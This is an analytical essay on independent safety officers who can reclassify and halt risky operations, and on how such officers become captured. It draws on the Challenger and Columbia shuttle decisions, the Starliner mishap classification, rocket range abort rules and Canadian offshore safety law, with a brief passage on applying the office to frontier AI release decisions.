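# Independent safety officers with power to reclassify and halt risky events, and how they are captured

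## What an independent safety officer is, and the case for having one

An independent safety officer is a person or small body that has authority over safety decisions in a dangerous enterprise and does not answer to the managers responsible for schedule, cost or revenue. The need for such an office can be seen in the events of the evening of January 27, 1986, when NASA was preparing to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

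Forecasters expected a very cold night, with the temperature at about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, worried about the O-rings, the rubber rings that seal the joints between booster segments against hot gas. Cold rubber is stiffer and fills a gap more slowly. Engineer Roger Boisjoly compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest launch so far, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had blown past a seal and blackened the grease behind it. In a teleconference that began at about 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

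George Hardy, a deputy director at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, said that the advice appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the shuttle might not fly until April as a result. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that they were getting nowhere. By Boisjoly's account, Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers conferred, and Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, and all seven people aboard died.

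Hardy's remark had given Thiokol something close to a veto, and Thiokol's managers gave it up within half an hour. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for delay. NASA's managers told him that it was not his concern and that they would pass his points on "in advisory capacity". They then telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, about the recovery ships and the ice on the pad, but did not mention the O-rings. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) found that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

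Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and none was on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. The Rogers Commission's account of that night includes no one outside the launch chain of command with authority to stop the launch over the seals. The range safety officer could destroy a stray rocket to protect people on the ground, but this power could not help the crew, and the officer used it on the boosters only after the shuttle had broken up.

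### Two powers and a position

An independent safety officer sits outside line management, the chain of managers responsible for delivering the project, and has two powers. The first is to classify events, which means deciding how serious an anomaly, an incident, a test result or a planned activity that carries serious risk is. Rules usually attach a response to each category, so changing an event's category (reclassification) also changes what everyone else has to do. The second is to hold, pause, cancel or refuse an activity without line management's consent. A higher authority may still be able to override the halt, but somebody then has to make that decision and take responsibility for it.

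At Marshall, Mulloy held both powers. In the summer of 1985, after a flight came back with badly eroded seals, he placed a launch constraint on later flights, which marked the problem as serious enough to justify not launching. He then waived the constraint six times in a row. According to the Rogers Commission, neither Aldrich nor his superior knew of the constraint or the waivers. A safety officer would have needed both powers, because one who could only classify problems could not have stopped the waivers, and one who could only halt launches might never have learned of a reason to do so.

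### Why those who pay for stopping read the evidence leniently

The argument for taking these powers away from line managers applies even to careful ones. Cancelling a launch has immediate and certain consequences for them, because someone has to explain the delay and the expense. An accident is only a possibility, and on most days the doubtful part holds. If it fails, most of the loss falls on other people, in this case on a crew whom nobody had told about the cold and the seals. A manager in that position will want stronger evidence before stopping than someone unaffected by the delay, and will sincerely believe that the evidence is weak.

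The evidence that night could be read that way. Thiokol's engineers pointed to the soot on the coldest flight, and someone on the line replied that gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern. Lund is the most telling witness, because he gave two answers within a few hours on much the same data. He told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening the roles switched and his side was looking for proof that the motor would fail. They could not have found such proof. One member of the Commission pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals held even on the fatal flight.

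Not everyone present remembered pressure. Mason said that the remarks from Marshall made little difference to him, and Hardy described a full discussion in which anyone could speak. The argument still holds, because it depends on who bore the consequences of delay, not on whether anyone applied open pressure.

The case for an independent officer also has to account for the delays that managers had already ordered that week. They called off one Challenger launch attempt because bad weather was forecast and another, on January 27, because crosswinds at the emergency runway exceeded the limit, so they were able to accept a delay. But the crosswind rule set a numerical limit, while no launch rule covered the temperature of the booster joints, as Mulloy pointed out. The lenient reading did harm where the rules left room for judgement, which is also where an independent officer matters most.

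Engineers and managers also differed in their estimates of the risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. For failure of the main engines alone, an independent consultant guessed 1 or 2 in 100, Marshall's engineers 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000 and NASA's management 1 in 100,000. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design.

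*Challenger* was lost on the shuttle program's twenty-fifth flight. Management's figure implied about a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing a vehicle by then, compared with more than 1 in 5 on the engineers' figure. These estimates come from interviews and documents, not a controlled comparison, and Feynman left open whether the managers believed their number or only gave it to outsiders. Either way, the most optimistic estimate came from the people responsible for the flight schedule.

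### Little's statement of the case, and his limit to it

The philosopher Daniel Little argues in *Empowering the safety officer?* (2018) that a large organisation should create a position outside the chain of command whose holder's only interest is safety, because the normal hierarchy tends to protect production schedules. Little thinks that if such an officer had been in the launch hierarchy in 1986, there is a good chance he would have listened to the Thiokol engineers and held the countdown until the weather warmed.

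That is a guess about what would have happened, and the official inquiry, the Rogers Commission, emphasized poor communication instead. In the Commission's view, the people who made the final decision did not know the facts, and would very probably not have launched if they had. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. But poor communication cannot be the whole explanation. Mulloy, Hardy and the other Marshall managers on the call were in a position to hold the launch, and they argued against the engineers' case after hearing it at length from the engineers themselves. If poor communication were the whole explanation, better reporting would be the remedy, and a safety officer would need a way to reach decision-makers more than a veto.

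The Rogers Commission's remedy went beyond reporting. Senior astronauts had asked for a safety organisation independent of shuttle management, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senior Astronauts Urge Shuttle Safety Agency* (1986). The Commission then recommended a safety office under an associate administrator who would report directly to the head of NASA, with "direct authority" for safety throughout the agency and no part in running its programmes. NASA created the office. The agency's description of it listed audits, trend analysis, a confidential reporting channel and "a separate and independent assessment function", but no power to halt a launch. That left the office's authority to halt launches vague, and the issue arose again some sixteen years later with the foam strikes on the shuttle *Columbia*.

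Little would limit the officer's discretion in some operations. He cites James Mahaffey's history of nuclear accidents, *Atomic Accidents*, for cases in which mid-level workers improvised in response to a developing problem and made it worse. He concludes that safety in a nuclear plant comes from rigid adherence to procedures written beforehand, and that the officer should make sure operators follow them rather than judge the best response himself. Little does not say which other operations resemble a reactor in this respect. Whether it is safe to stop seems to matter. A shuttle can stay on its pad if the launch is halted, but operators in the middle of a reactor upset have no equivalent safe option, and a safety officer who intervenes on his own judgement is also improvising.

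### How the office differs from its neighbours

Sports grounds provide a familiar version of the role. *Safety Officer*, guidance from Britain's Sports Grounds Safety Authority (SGSA), puts one named person in overall control of safety on the day of an event. The officer must be able to take any safety decision without referring to senior management, the board or the organisers, and must have no other duties that day. Nobody else, including broadcasters and sponsors, should decide anything that could affect safety without the officer's agreement. On all other days the officer is a principal adviser to the management and may do other work. British safety certificates commonly reduce a ground's capacity to zero if it has no named safety officer, so a match can still be played but without spectators. The guidance describes how the role should work and does not record how often safety officers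 stand up to a club's chairman.

A safety adviser, unlike an independent safety officer, cannot reclassify or halt a risky event. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review plans that NASA referred to it and advise the agency's head on hazards. The panel began looking at the shuttle in 1971, but the Rogers Commission found no sign that it had ever considered the details of the booster joint. Even if the panel had done so and advised against flying, NASA could have launched anyway.

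Auditors check whether records and controls are what the organisation claims, usually at intervals or after the fact, and their sanction is a bad report or a refusal to sign. A regulator is outside the organisation and gets its powers from law. It may be able to shut down a whole plant, which most insiders cannot, but it is seldom there at eleven at night when somebody asks for five minutes off the line.

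The most similar arrangement to an independent safety officer is a rule that any worker may stop the work. Little praises this rule in surgery, reporting that serious errors fall when every member of the team may halt a procedure, though he gives no figures of his own. The rule draws on everyone's expertise, whereas a single officer's knowledge is limited. Its weakness is that the nurse or technician who calls the halt has another job to do and returns to it under the same manager. McDonald and Boisjoly knew enough but lacked the standing to make others act on what they knew. An organisation can sensibly have both the rule and the officer.

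### False stops, missed stops and capture

An officer with these powers can make two kinds of error. A false stop halts something that would have caused no serious harm, and a missed stop is a failure to halt something that then causes it. A missed stop is evident from the harm that follows, but a false stop is hard to tell from one that prevented harm. The *Challenger* launch was a missed stop, and a presidential commission investigated it publicly. Had Thiokol held to its 53-degree minimum, the launch would have been delayed at some expense. Nobody could have shown that the delay had saved seven lives, and people at Marshall might well have remembered it as a false stop.

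Capture is a lasting shift in an overseer's decisions towards the interests of those it oversees. It can happen without bribery. The officer may depend on the project's managers for information, staff or his next job, or may grow tired of being the person who delays everyone by a week. After some years he classifies events much as the managers would have, although he keeps his title and formal powers.

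### Why the office comes up for frontier AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The company that trained it can release it as a service on its own computers or publish its parameters for anyone to download. Before release, the company tests what the model can do, such as whether it could help someone break into computer systems. It then compares the results with its safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards. This comparison is a form of classification, and a decision to delay the release is a halt. In an ordinary company structure, both powers belong to people who also answer for revenue and the release date, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on outsiders. This is the reason for the proposal to give both powers to someone else. OpenAI, one of the leading developers,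 has a Safety and Security Committee on its board for this purpose. The parallel with a shuttle launch is imperfect, because Thiokol's engineers knew what would follow if a seal burned through, whereas testers of a new model may disagree about what a worrying result means. A company can also switch off a service that it runs itself, though it cannot recall parameters that others have downloaded.

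## How the category given to an event decides what happens next

Whoever classifies an event often decides whether anybody will need the power to halt. When someone notices a problem, such as debris in a launch film or a thruster that stops responding, an official gives it a category. The category determines whom to tell, what to analyse, who investigates, and whether the next flight must wait for the answer. If the official picks a low category, the flight goes ahead without anyone having decided against stopping it, because no rule required anyone to consider stopping it.

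NASA's *Reporting, Investigating, and Recordkeeping for Mishaps, Close Calls*, a procedure for the agency's Langley Research Center in Virginia, requires supervisors to report an event and a safety official to classify it as a Type A, B, C or D mishap or as a close call. The official then notifies headquarters. Under NASA's agency-wide requirements, the category determines who appoints the investigators, who endorses their report and which documents the report must contain (NASA, 2017). In the space shuttle programme, by contrast with Langley, the managers responsible for the launch schedule controlled the category.

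### The foam strike that became an "action"

The shuttle *Columbia* broke up during re-entry on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts aboard. During launch sixteen days earlier, insulating foam from the external fuel tank's left bipod ramp had struck the left wing. The ramp was a wedge of foam, shaped by hand, over one of the fittings that joined the tank to the orbiter. Foam had also come off the left bipod ramp three months before, on flight STS-112. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counts NASA's decision to keep flying after STS-112 among those most directly linked to the accident.

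On October 7, 2002, cameras filmed an object falling from the tank of the shuttle *Atlantis* 33 seconds after launch. It left a gouge about 3 inches deep in the insulation on a booster attachment ring, and the crew's photographs showed that a piece of the tank's foam ramp measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches was missing. The group that reviewed launch imagery recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly. Under that category, a specific NASA organisation had to solve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. NASA had used the category for every earlier loss of ramp foam it knew about.

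Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, chaired the board that rejected the recommendation. The board instead gave the External Tank Project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix by December 5. The next shuttle, STS-113, was due to launch before that deadline, on November 10. An open anomaly would have required NASA to solve the problem or prove that flying was safe before launching STS-113, but an open action did not. The deadline then slipped until after the planned return of STS-107, *Columbia*'s flight.

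The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the schedule appeared to have influenced this choice. If STS-113 had slipped past early December, the crew waiting on the International Space Station would have exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit, and NASA would have missed its target date for launching Node 2, the next large section of the station.

The foam did come up at the readiness review for STS-113 on October 31. The tank project's manager wrongly told the meeting that the ramp's design had not changed, and cited the experience of the workers who applied the foam as a reason to fly. NASA's headquarters safety office put the chance of no further loss from that area at 99 percent. The Board later counted seven losses on the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss over the next two flights was about one in five. Two of the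 seven losses were discovered only after the accident, but the safety office had also left out three that NASA already knew about.

NASA's associate administrator for safety examined the case for flying, and those at the meeting agreed to call foam loss an "accepted risk" rather than "not a safety-of-flight issue". The new label was more serious but required no action before launch. NASA changed neither the tank nor the hazard analysis, and STS-113 flew. The safety staff had also supplied the most reassuring number at the meeting, so giving them the decision might have changed little.

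The readiness documents for *Columbia*'s flight did not discuss the foam loss on STS-112, because programme rules did not require discussion of an event classed only as an "action". After foam struck *Columbia*, managers declined to ask for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit and treated the damage as a maintenance matter.

The Board believed that a more serious category in October might have made managers respond differently to the second strike, or might have kept *Columbia* on the ground. Several NASA managers later said they had made a serious error in accepting the case for flying. But earlier anomaly classifications had not stopped the shuttle for long, and NASA had been closing foam anomalies with weak justification for twenty years.

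### How repetition lowers a category

The shuttle's specifications allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank beyond normal surface wear. The four losses from the left ramp that NASA knew about before *Columbia*'s last flight met with these responses, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board:

| Flight | Foam lost | Category | NASA's response before the next flight |
|---|---|---|---|
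| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | In-Flight Anomaly | Repaired the orbiter's tiles and closed the anomaly |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Edge of a patch up to 28 inches across | In-Flight Anomaly | Made vent holes in the nearby foam and closed the anomaly |
| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Two In-Flight Anomalies | One office closed its anomaly as an "accepted flight risk", the other as no safety issue |
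| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | "Action" | Launched with the cause unresolved |

In 1983 NASA dealt with the damage but not its cause. In 1990 it acted on a suspected cause that it was still studying thirteen years later. In early 1992 it launched STS-45 before resolving a debris anomaly from STS-42, the first time it had flown with a debris anomaly still open. STS-45 came back with two gouges in a panel on the leading edge of its right wing. NASA attributed them to "most likely orbital debris" and cleared the next flight, although its safety office was still expressing concern two days before that launch.

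The shuttle programme classed a problem as "in family" if NASA had experienced, analysed and understood it before, and as "out of family" if it was new or fell outside the expected range. Under this definition, foam loss moved closer to being classed as "in family" each time a shuttle landed safely, even though nobody had established why the foam came off. The definition also let the programme approve a result outside the limits as "in family", so the people who wanted to fly decided on the exceptions.

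The booster joint that failed on *Challenger* had a similar history, except that NASA moved it to a more serious category. NASA had first rated the joint Criticality 1R, the R meaning that a second seal would back up the first. In December 1982, after tests cast doubt on the second seal, it changed the rating to Criticality 1, meaning that the failure of a single part could destroy the vehicle. Under the new rating the joint broke the programme's redundancy rule, so it needed a waiver, which NASA headquarters granted in March 1983. Flights continued with the same joint. The Rogers Commission found that Marshall's problem-tracking system still listed it as 1R more than five weeks after the accident. Mulloy's six waivers of the 1985 launch constraint also allowed flights to continue, but each applied to a single flight, while the 1983 waiver covered the whole programme.

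In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She found the same sequence repeating in the joint's history. A flight or test produced a sign of danger, and NASA and Thiokol officially acknowledged that the risk had risen. Engineers then reviewed the evidence and concluded that the joint would still work, managers officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Everyone came to expect the accepted damage, so only something worse would count as a warning next time.

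Vaughan argued that managers had followed the rules closely, not knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule, and that the engineers who later opposed the launch had taken part in the earlier decisions to accept the damage. A safety officer sitting through the same reviews could also come to accept it. Vaughan reconstructed the decisions of only one programme. The Columbia board described a very similar pattern in decisions about the foam, but she worked with the board on its report, so its agreement with her is not fully independent support.

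### The Columbia board's remedy

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted to take the category away from the programme. Its recommendation R7.5-1 called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority, which would "decide what is and is not an anomalous event". The authority would have these other duties:

- set and maintain the technical standards for the whole shuttle programme;
- act as the only body able to waive those standards;
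- analyse trends and risks, from single subsystems up to the whole enterprise;
- own the systems for analysing failures and reporting hazards;
- analyse hazards that cut across the different parts of the shuttle;
- verify independently that each shuttle was ready to launch;
- approve the terms for recertifying the shuttle for longer service.

Several of these duties address gaps in the foam and booster cases. If only the authority could grant waivers, a project manager could not have lifted his own launch constraint. If it had owned the hazard reports, somebody would have had a reason to revise the foam analysis after STS-112, when no process required it. The recommendation also separated the authority from schedule and programme cost. NASA built a technical authority after 2003, but two decades later the agency again did not classify a serious event in a crewed programme.

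### Starliner: twenty months without a category

Boeing's Starliner capsule launched on June 5, 2024, carrying the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on a test flight planned for eight to fourteen days. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the space station. According to NASA's investigation report, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), the capsule could no longer move forward and could not dock until controllers recovered some of the thrusters. They recovered four, and Starliner docked.

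In 2024, NASA could have declared a Type A mishap or a high-visibility close call for Starliner's crewed flight, but it declared neither. A Type A mishap, its most serious class, covers damage and mission failure costing $2 million or more, the loss of a crewed craft, or an unexpected departure from controlled flight, with some exceptions. A high-visibility close call covers incidents that senior leaders judge to have a large effect on a programme or to attract great public, media or political interest. NASA had used the close-call category after Starliner's first uncrewed flight went wrong in 2019.

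Tribou's *'There will be accountability'* quotes the explanation given by Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025: "Concern for the Starliner program's reputation influenced that decision." In the remarks Tribou reports, Isaacman did not name who made the decision, but he said leadership had failed at several levels, up to Bill Nelson, the administrator at the time. NASASpaceflight (2026), citing Isaacman's letter to staff, reported that after the decision the Commercial Crew Program, which managed the Starliner contract, first investigated itself.

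Clark (2025) reports in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* that a declaration would have moved responsibility for the investigation to NASA's safety office. Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, told a public meeting that without one it had been unclear who owned the risk and who would decide. Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program were signalling that the astronauts would come home on Starliner, but other parts of NASA disagreed. Precourt thought NASA should have ruled out Starliner for the crew's return until somebody showed that the failures would not recur. Many of those involved instead thought their job was to prove it safe for the crew. Some told the investigators they felt NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, the same reversal Lund had described after *Challenger*.

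NASA nonetheless made the cautious decision in August 2024 to bring Starliner back empty, and the two astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule the following March. During the empty descent another thruster failed, leaving only one to control that axis, and according to the investigation report, losing that one would have killed a crew. Starliner is weaker evidence than *Columbia* that the category decides the outcome, because even without a declaration, managers refused the risky return. But because there was no declaration, they lacked a clear line of decision during the flight and an independent inquiry straight after it.

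NASA chartered an independent investigation in February 2025, about five months after the capsule landed. The team finished in November and recommended a Type A classification, partly to get the event into NASA's mishap database, where later programmes could find it. Isaacman accepted the recommendation and announced it on February 19, 2026, about twenty months after the docking. He had flown twice on SpaceX's competing capsule, but the investigators had completed their report before he took office. The reclassification came from an outside team and a new agency head who had no part in the original decision, not from a safety officer.

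NASA (2026) said it chose the new category, Type A, because of the loss of manoeuvrability near the station and the costs. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) put the costs at about $200 million, a hundred times the $2 million threshold. Several reports compared the flight with *Challenger* and *Columbia*, which were also Type A mishaps, and Isaacman had to explain that he did not mean to equate them. Type A covers everything from $2 million in costs to the loss of a crew, so it is useful for triggering an investigation but gives little indication of how bad an event was.

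The investigation report made 61 recommendations, and Isaacman said that NASA would not fly another crew on Starliner until it understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reported in June that the date of the next flight, which will carry no crew, was still under review because of unfinished work on propulsion. The new category does not fully explain this caution, because NASA had already decided in November 2025 that the next Starliner would carry only cargo, and the thruster problems would have delayed the flight whatever the event was called.

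### Fixed definitions, judgement and a one-way rule

Fixed definitions leave managers less to argue about. When a NASA research aircraft landed in Houston with its wheels up, the event counted as a Type A mishap although both people aboard were unhurt, and nobody had to estimate what might have happened. But a fixed definition covers only what its drafters foresaw. The NASA (2014) table of classes applied the loss-of-control test to crewed aircraft, whereas the definition SpacePolicyOnline gave in 2026 also covers spacecraft. A test based on cost and injury would also have missed the foam strike on STS-112, which damaged some insulation and hurt nobody.

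It might also have missed the debris strike on STS-27R in 1988, which knocked a tile off *Atlantis*. The flight's commander later told the Columbia board that hot gas might have burned through the skin there if a thick aluminium plate had not happened to be underneath. NASA classed that strike as an In-Flight Anomaly, a category that did not depend on the size of the loss.

Leaders can use their judgement to classify such cases. NASA used its "high-visibility close call" category in 2013, after the astronaut Luca Parmitano nearly drowned on a spacewalk. But this discretion also lets leaders withhold a category. The risk is greater when the category depends partly on public interest, because a manager worried about the programme's reputation has a strong reason not to apply it.

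Even when the definition is fixed, someone has to apply it. Wilmore lost control of Starliner before docking, and everyone involved knew it, yet the flight had no mishap category until 2026. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel has recommended that NASA require the timely declaration of a mishap or close call for any anomaly that affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. That would make it harder to avoid declaring an event, but NASA could still close a declared event quickly on poor evidence, as it did with the foam anomalies.

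A one-way rule would address this second problem by letting the safety officer raise an event's category alone but requiring a second signature to lower it, preferably from someone else with no stake in the schedule. A wrongly lowered category is harder to notice than a wrongly raised one, because the analysis that would have exposed the mistake never takes place. When a category is wrongly raised, people soon complain about the unnecessary analysis. However, categories will tend to creep upwards under this rule, and people may stop taking the top one seriously if half of all events end up there.

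The rule is a design option with no known trial in spaceflight. Neither the Columbia board nor the safety panel proposed it. Recommendation R7.5-1 would have let a single authority raise or lower an event's category, so if that authority had come to think like the shuttle managers, it could have downgraded events as freely as they did.

The rule would have made a difference in the shuttle cases only if it covered more than formal downgrades. In October 2002 managers declined to give the STS-112 foam a category, then let the deadline for the action slip. After STS-7, NASA closed the anomaly once it had repaired the tiles, and in 1985 Mulloy left his launch constraint in force but waived it for each flight. All of these steps had the effect of a downgrade, so all would need the second signature. The officer would also have to want the higher category, but in October 2002 NASA's safety office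 was telling managers that the foam had a 99 percent chance of staying on.

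## How a halt works, and why a power to stop goes unused

An officer who puts an event in the right category may still have to stop something. The rule that allows it is often a single sentence saying that he may halt unsafe work. How well it works depends on terms that the sentence can easily leave out:

- who may give the order;
- what grounds they need, and who has to prove what;
- how much time passes between the order and the actual stop;
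- whether the order can hold an activity before it starts, pause it partway or cancel it;
- what happens if nobody decides, or if information is missing;
- who may override the order;
- when the order lapses;
- who permits a restart.

American rocket ranges, Canada's Atlantic oilfields and the Gulf of Mexico oil industry each set these terms differently. In the Gulf, eleven men died in 2010 on a rig where everyone had the power to stop work.

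### Rocket ranges: limits drawn before launch

The range safety officer, who can destroy a stray rocket by radio command, works outside the team flying the mission. Analysts decide before the flight how much danger is acceptable and set limits accordingly, much as clinical trials fix statistical stopping rules in advance. The officer acts if the rocket crosses those limits.

The limits start from a cap on public risk. Under the federal launch rules in eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, an operator may begin a flight only if the expected number of casualties among the public is no more than 1 in 10,000. Analysts multiply the probability of each possible failure (p) by the number of people it would hurt on average (c), then add up the results:

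E = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

Suppose a failure has a 1 in 100 chance and would hurt 0.01 people on average, because the debris would nearly always land in empty sea. That failure alone would use up the whole allowance. The risk to any one member of the public must also stay below 1 in a million. People working at neighbouring launch sites have looser limits of 2 in 10,000 for the group and 1 in 100,000 for each person.

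An average can hide a small chance of a catastrophe, since one chance in a million of hurting 100 people also comes to 1 in 10,000. The rules therefore add a test in which analysts assume that a failure has happened, however unlikely it is, and estimate the casualties in areas the operator does not control. If the estimate for any foreseeable failure is above 1 in 1,000, the operator must be able to abort the flight or satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the vehicle is reliable enough without an abort system. If the estimate is above 1 in 100, the abort system must meet a stricter standard.

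To turn these figures into boundaries, analysts work out where debris would land from each point on the paths the rocket might take, including after a malfunction. They then set the boundary back to allow for the delay between a breach and the abort system activating. If a rocket is drifting towards a coast at 500 metres per second, a three-second delay moves the boundary 1.5 kilometres further out to sea. The boundary also must not trigger an abort that would put the public at more risk than letting the rocket fly on.

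The rules also require the system to abort the flight if the tracking data are invalid and the rocket could still cross a limit. It must do the same if the rocket nears a condition that could disable the abort system and flying on might breach a limit.

Before liftoff, the safety staff have much less power. A commercial operator must appoint a mission director, who gives final approval to proceed, and a safety official with direct access to the director. The official monitors compliance independently and may examine every part of the operation. The director must ensure that the official's concerns are addressed, but the rules give the official no veto, so he cannot hold the countdown on his own authority. An official who finds the director's answer inadequate is still better placed than McDonald was at the *Challenger* launch, because he can reach the person who decides.

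### Automatic termination and its delay on Starship

Operators have been moving the abort decision from the ground to the rocket. In an autonomous system, an onboard computer compares the rocket's position with stored limits and triggers the abort. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch from Florida in February 2017. The FAA definition of a flight safety system also covers cutting the engines' thrust so that the vehicle can land, so an abort doesn't have to destroy the vehicle.

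An autonomous system needs no radio command from the ground to end a flight, so pleading for a few more seconds cannot delay it. The people who set its limits make all the judgements in advance. The operator proposes those limits, and its licence application must include the numerical criteria and a map of the boundaries. FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) describes one acceptable way of meeting the requirement and leaves operators free to propose others. Anyone who wanted more lenient limits would have to get them approved months before launch, in a technical document that few people read.

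A correct order to halt can still take effect late. On April 20, 2023, during its first full test flight from Texas, SpaceX's Starship lost several engines and then its steering, and began to tumble. The autonomous onboard system gave the destruct command and the charges fired, but the rocket held together for about another 40 seconds before breaking up over the Gulf of Mexico. The FAA closed its investigation that September with 63 corrective actions, including further analysis and testing of the autonomous system.

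The allowance for delay in the federal rules covers the time until the abort system activates. Starship's delay came afterwards, between the charges firing and the rocket breaking up. Another clause requires analysts to account for failure of the abort system, which might cover such a case, but the charges apparently worked as designed. The designers had overestimated their effect on the rocket's structure.

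Range safety also has an advantage that few other halts share, because a rocket that crosses its limits has usually failed its mission already, and aborting the flight loses the operator little more. A halt on an oil platform, by contrast, stops work that may be going well.

### Canada's chief safety officer

The drilling rig *Ocean Ranger* sank off Newfoundland in a winter storm in 1982, killing all 84 people aboard. A Royal Commission blamed design faults, inadequate emergency training and poor enforcement of safety rules, according to the *Legislative Summary of Bill C-5* (Becklumb, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2013). Since the mid-1980s, the federal government has regulated oil and gas off Newfoundland and Nova Scotia jointly with each province, through a board for each area. Each board has a chief safety officer whose powers come from statute.

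Section 193 of the Government of Canada's *Canada–Newfoundland and Labrador Atlantic Accord Implementation and Offshore Renewable Energy Management Act* (2014) lets the chief safety officer, or an operational safety officer in the field, order an operation stopped or continued only on the officer's terms. The officer must believe on reasonable grounds that continuing the operation "is likely to result in serious bodily injury", and posts a notice at or near the scene.

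An order from an operational safety officer expires after 72 hours unless the chief safety officer confirms it. The officer must tell the chief immediately, and the chief may change or revoke the order. The Act sets no expiry for the chief's own orders. The operational officer can therefore act at once on his own judgement, but the chief must take responsibility within three days for the order to stand. The expiry favours the operator, since an order lapses if the chief does nothing.

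The company running the operation, or anyone else with money at stake in it, can have the order referred to a provincial court judge. The judge examines whether the order is needed and may confirm it or set it aside, and that decision is final. Whoever asked for the review must prove that the order is unnecessary, the reverse of the burden that Thiokol's engineers faced. Work may continue during the review only on the order's terms.

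The *Canada-Nova Scotia Offshore Petroleum Resources Accord Implementation Act* (2002) gives safety officers off Nova Scotia the same power on the same grounds. In 2024, the Government of Canada extended the Newfoundland power to offshore renewable energy projects such as wind farms. Disobeying the order is an offence.

The grounds are narrow. On an ordinary reading, a 1 in 100 chance of a blowout does not make serious injury "likely", even if the blowout could kill everyone aboard. The American launch rules would forbid a flight that posed a tiny fraction of that risk to the public. Section 193 also covers only bodily injury, so it does not apply to a spill that would physically harm nobody.

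The officer only advises on new work. He must send the board a written recommendation on each application to begin or change an operation, and the board must consider it before deciding. He therefore has the most power after drilling has started, when stopping costs the most.

Bill C-5, which created a new offshore health and safety regime in 2014, barred each board's chief executive from also serving as chief safety officer. Jeff Labonté, an official at the federal natural resources department, told a parliamentary committee that this would ensure someone always represented safety, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The bill also let ministers from both governments appoint a "special officer" whose orders supersede the chief safety officer's. Ministers may appoint one only to avoid a serious risk that no other power can deal with, so they cannot do it just to end a delay.

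The officer also gets some information directly from operators. The current Act requires them to notify him of any accident that causes or narrowly avoids causing death or serious injury, as soon as they know of it. He still relies on the operator to recognise and report a near miss.

### The Wells inquiry and the case for a separate regulator

On March 12, 2009, Cougar Flight 491, a helicopter taking workers to oil platforms off Newfoundland, crashed into the Atlantic, killing 17 of the 18 people aboard. The board appointed Robert Wells, a retired judge, to hold an inquiry into offshore helicopter safety. In his 2010 report, Wells recommended a separate safety regulator or, failing that, an autonomous safety division within the board. The board also oversaw oilfield development, and Wells wanted safety in the hands of people with no other task. Norway, Britain and Australia had already separated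 safety regulation from oversight of development.

Bill C-5 left safety with the boards. Labonté described them as arm's-length regulators with expertise in oil and gas, and said the bill wrote their existing practice into law. In a debate recorded by openparliament.ca (2013), one member of Parliament argued that the boards "are not safety agencies". The member cited the 1999 death of a worker, Shawn Hatcher, after which nobody faced charges.

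A separate regulator may make only a modest difference to an emergency stop, because the chief safety officer can issue an order without the board's consent. It matters more for the decision to let an operation begin, which the board makes. A separate regulator could have refused permission on safety grounds without being responsible for the pace of development. But it would have had to build its own knowledge of wells and platforms, or get it from the people it regulated.

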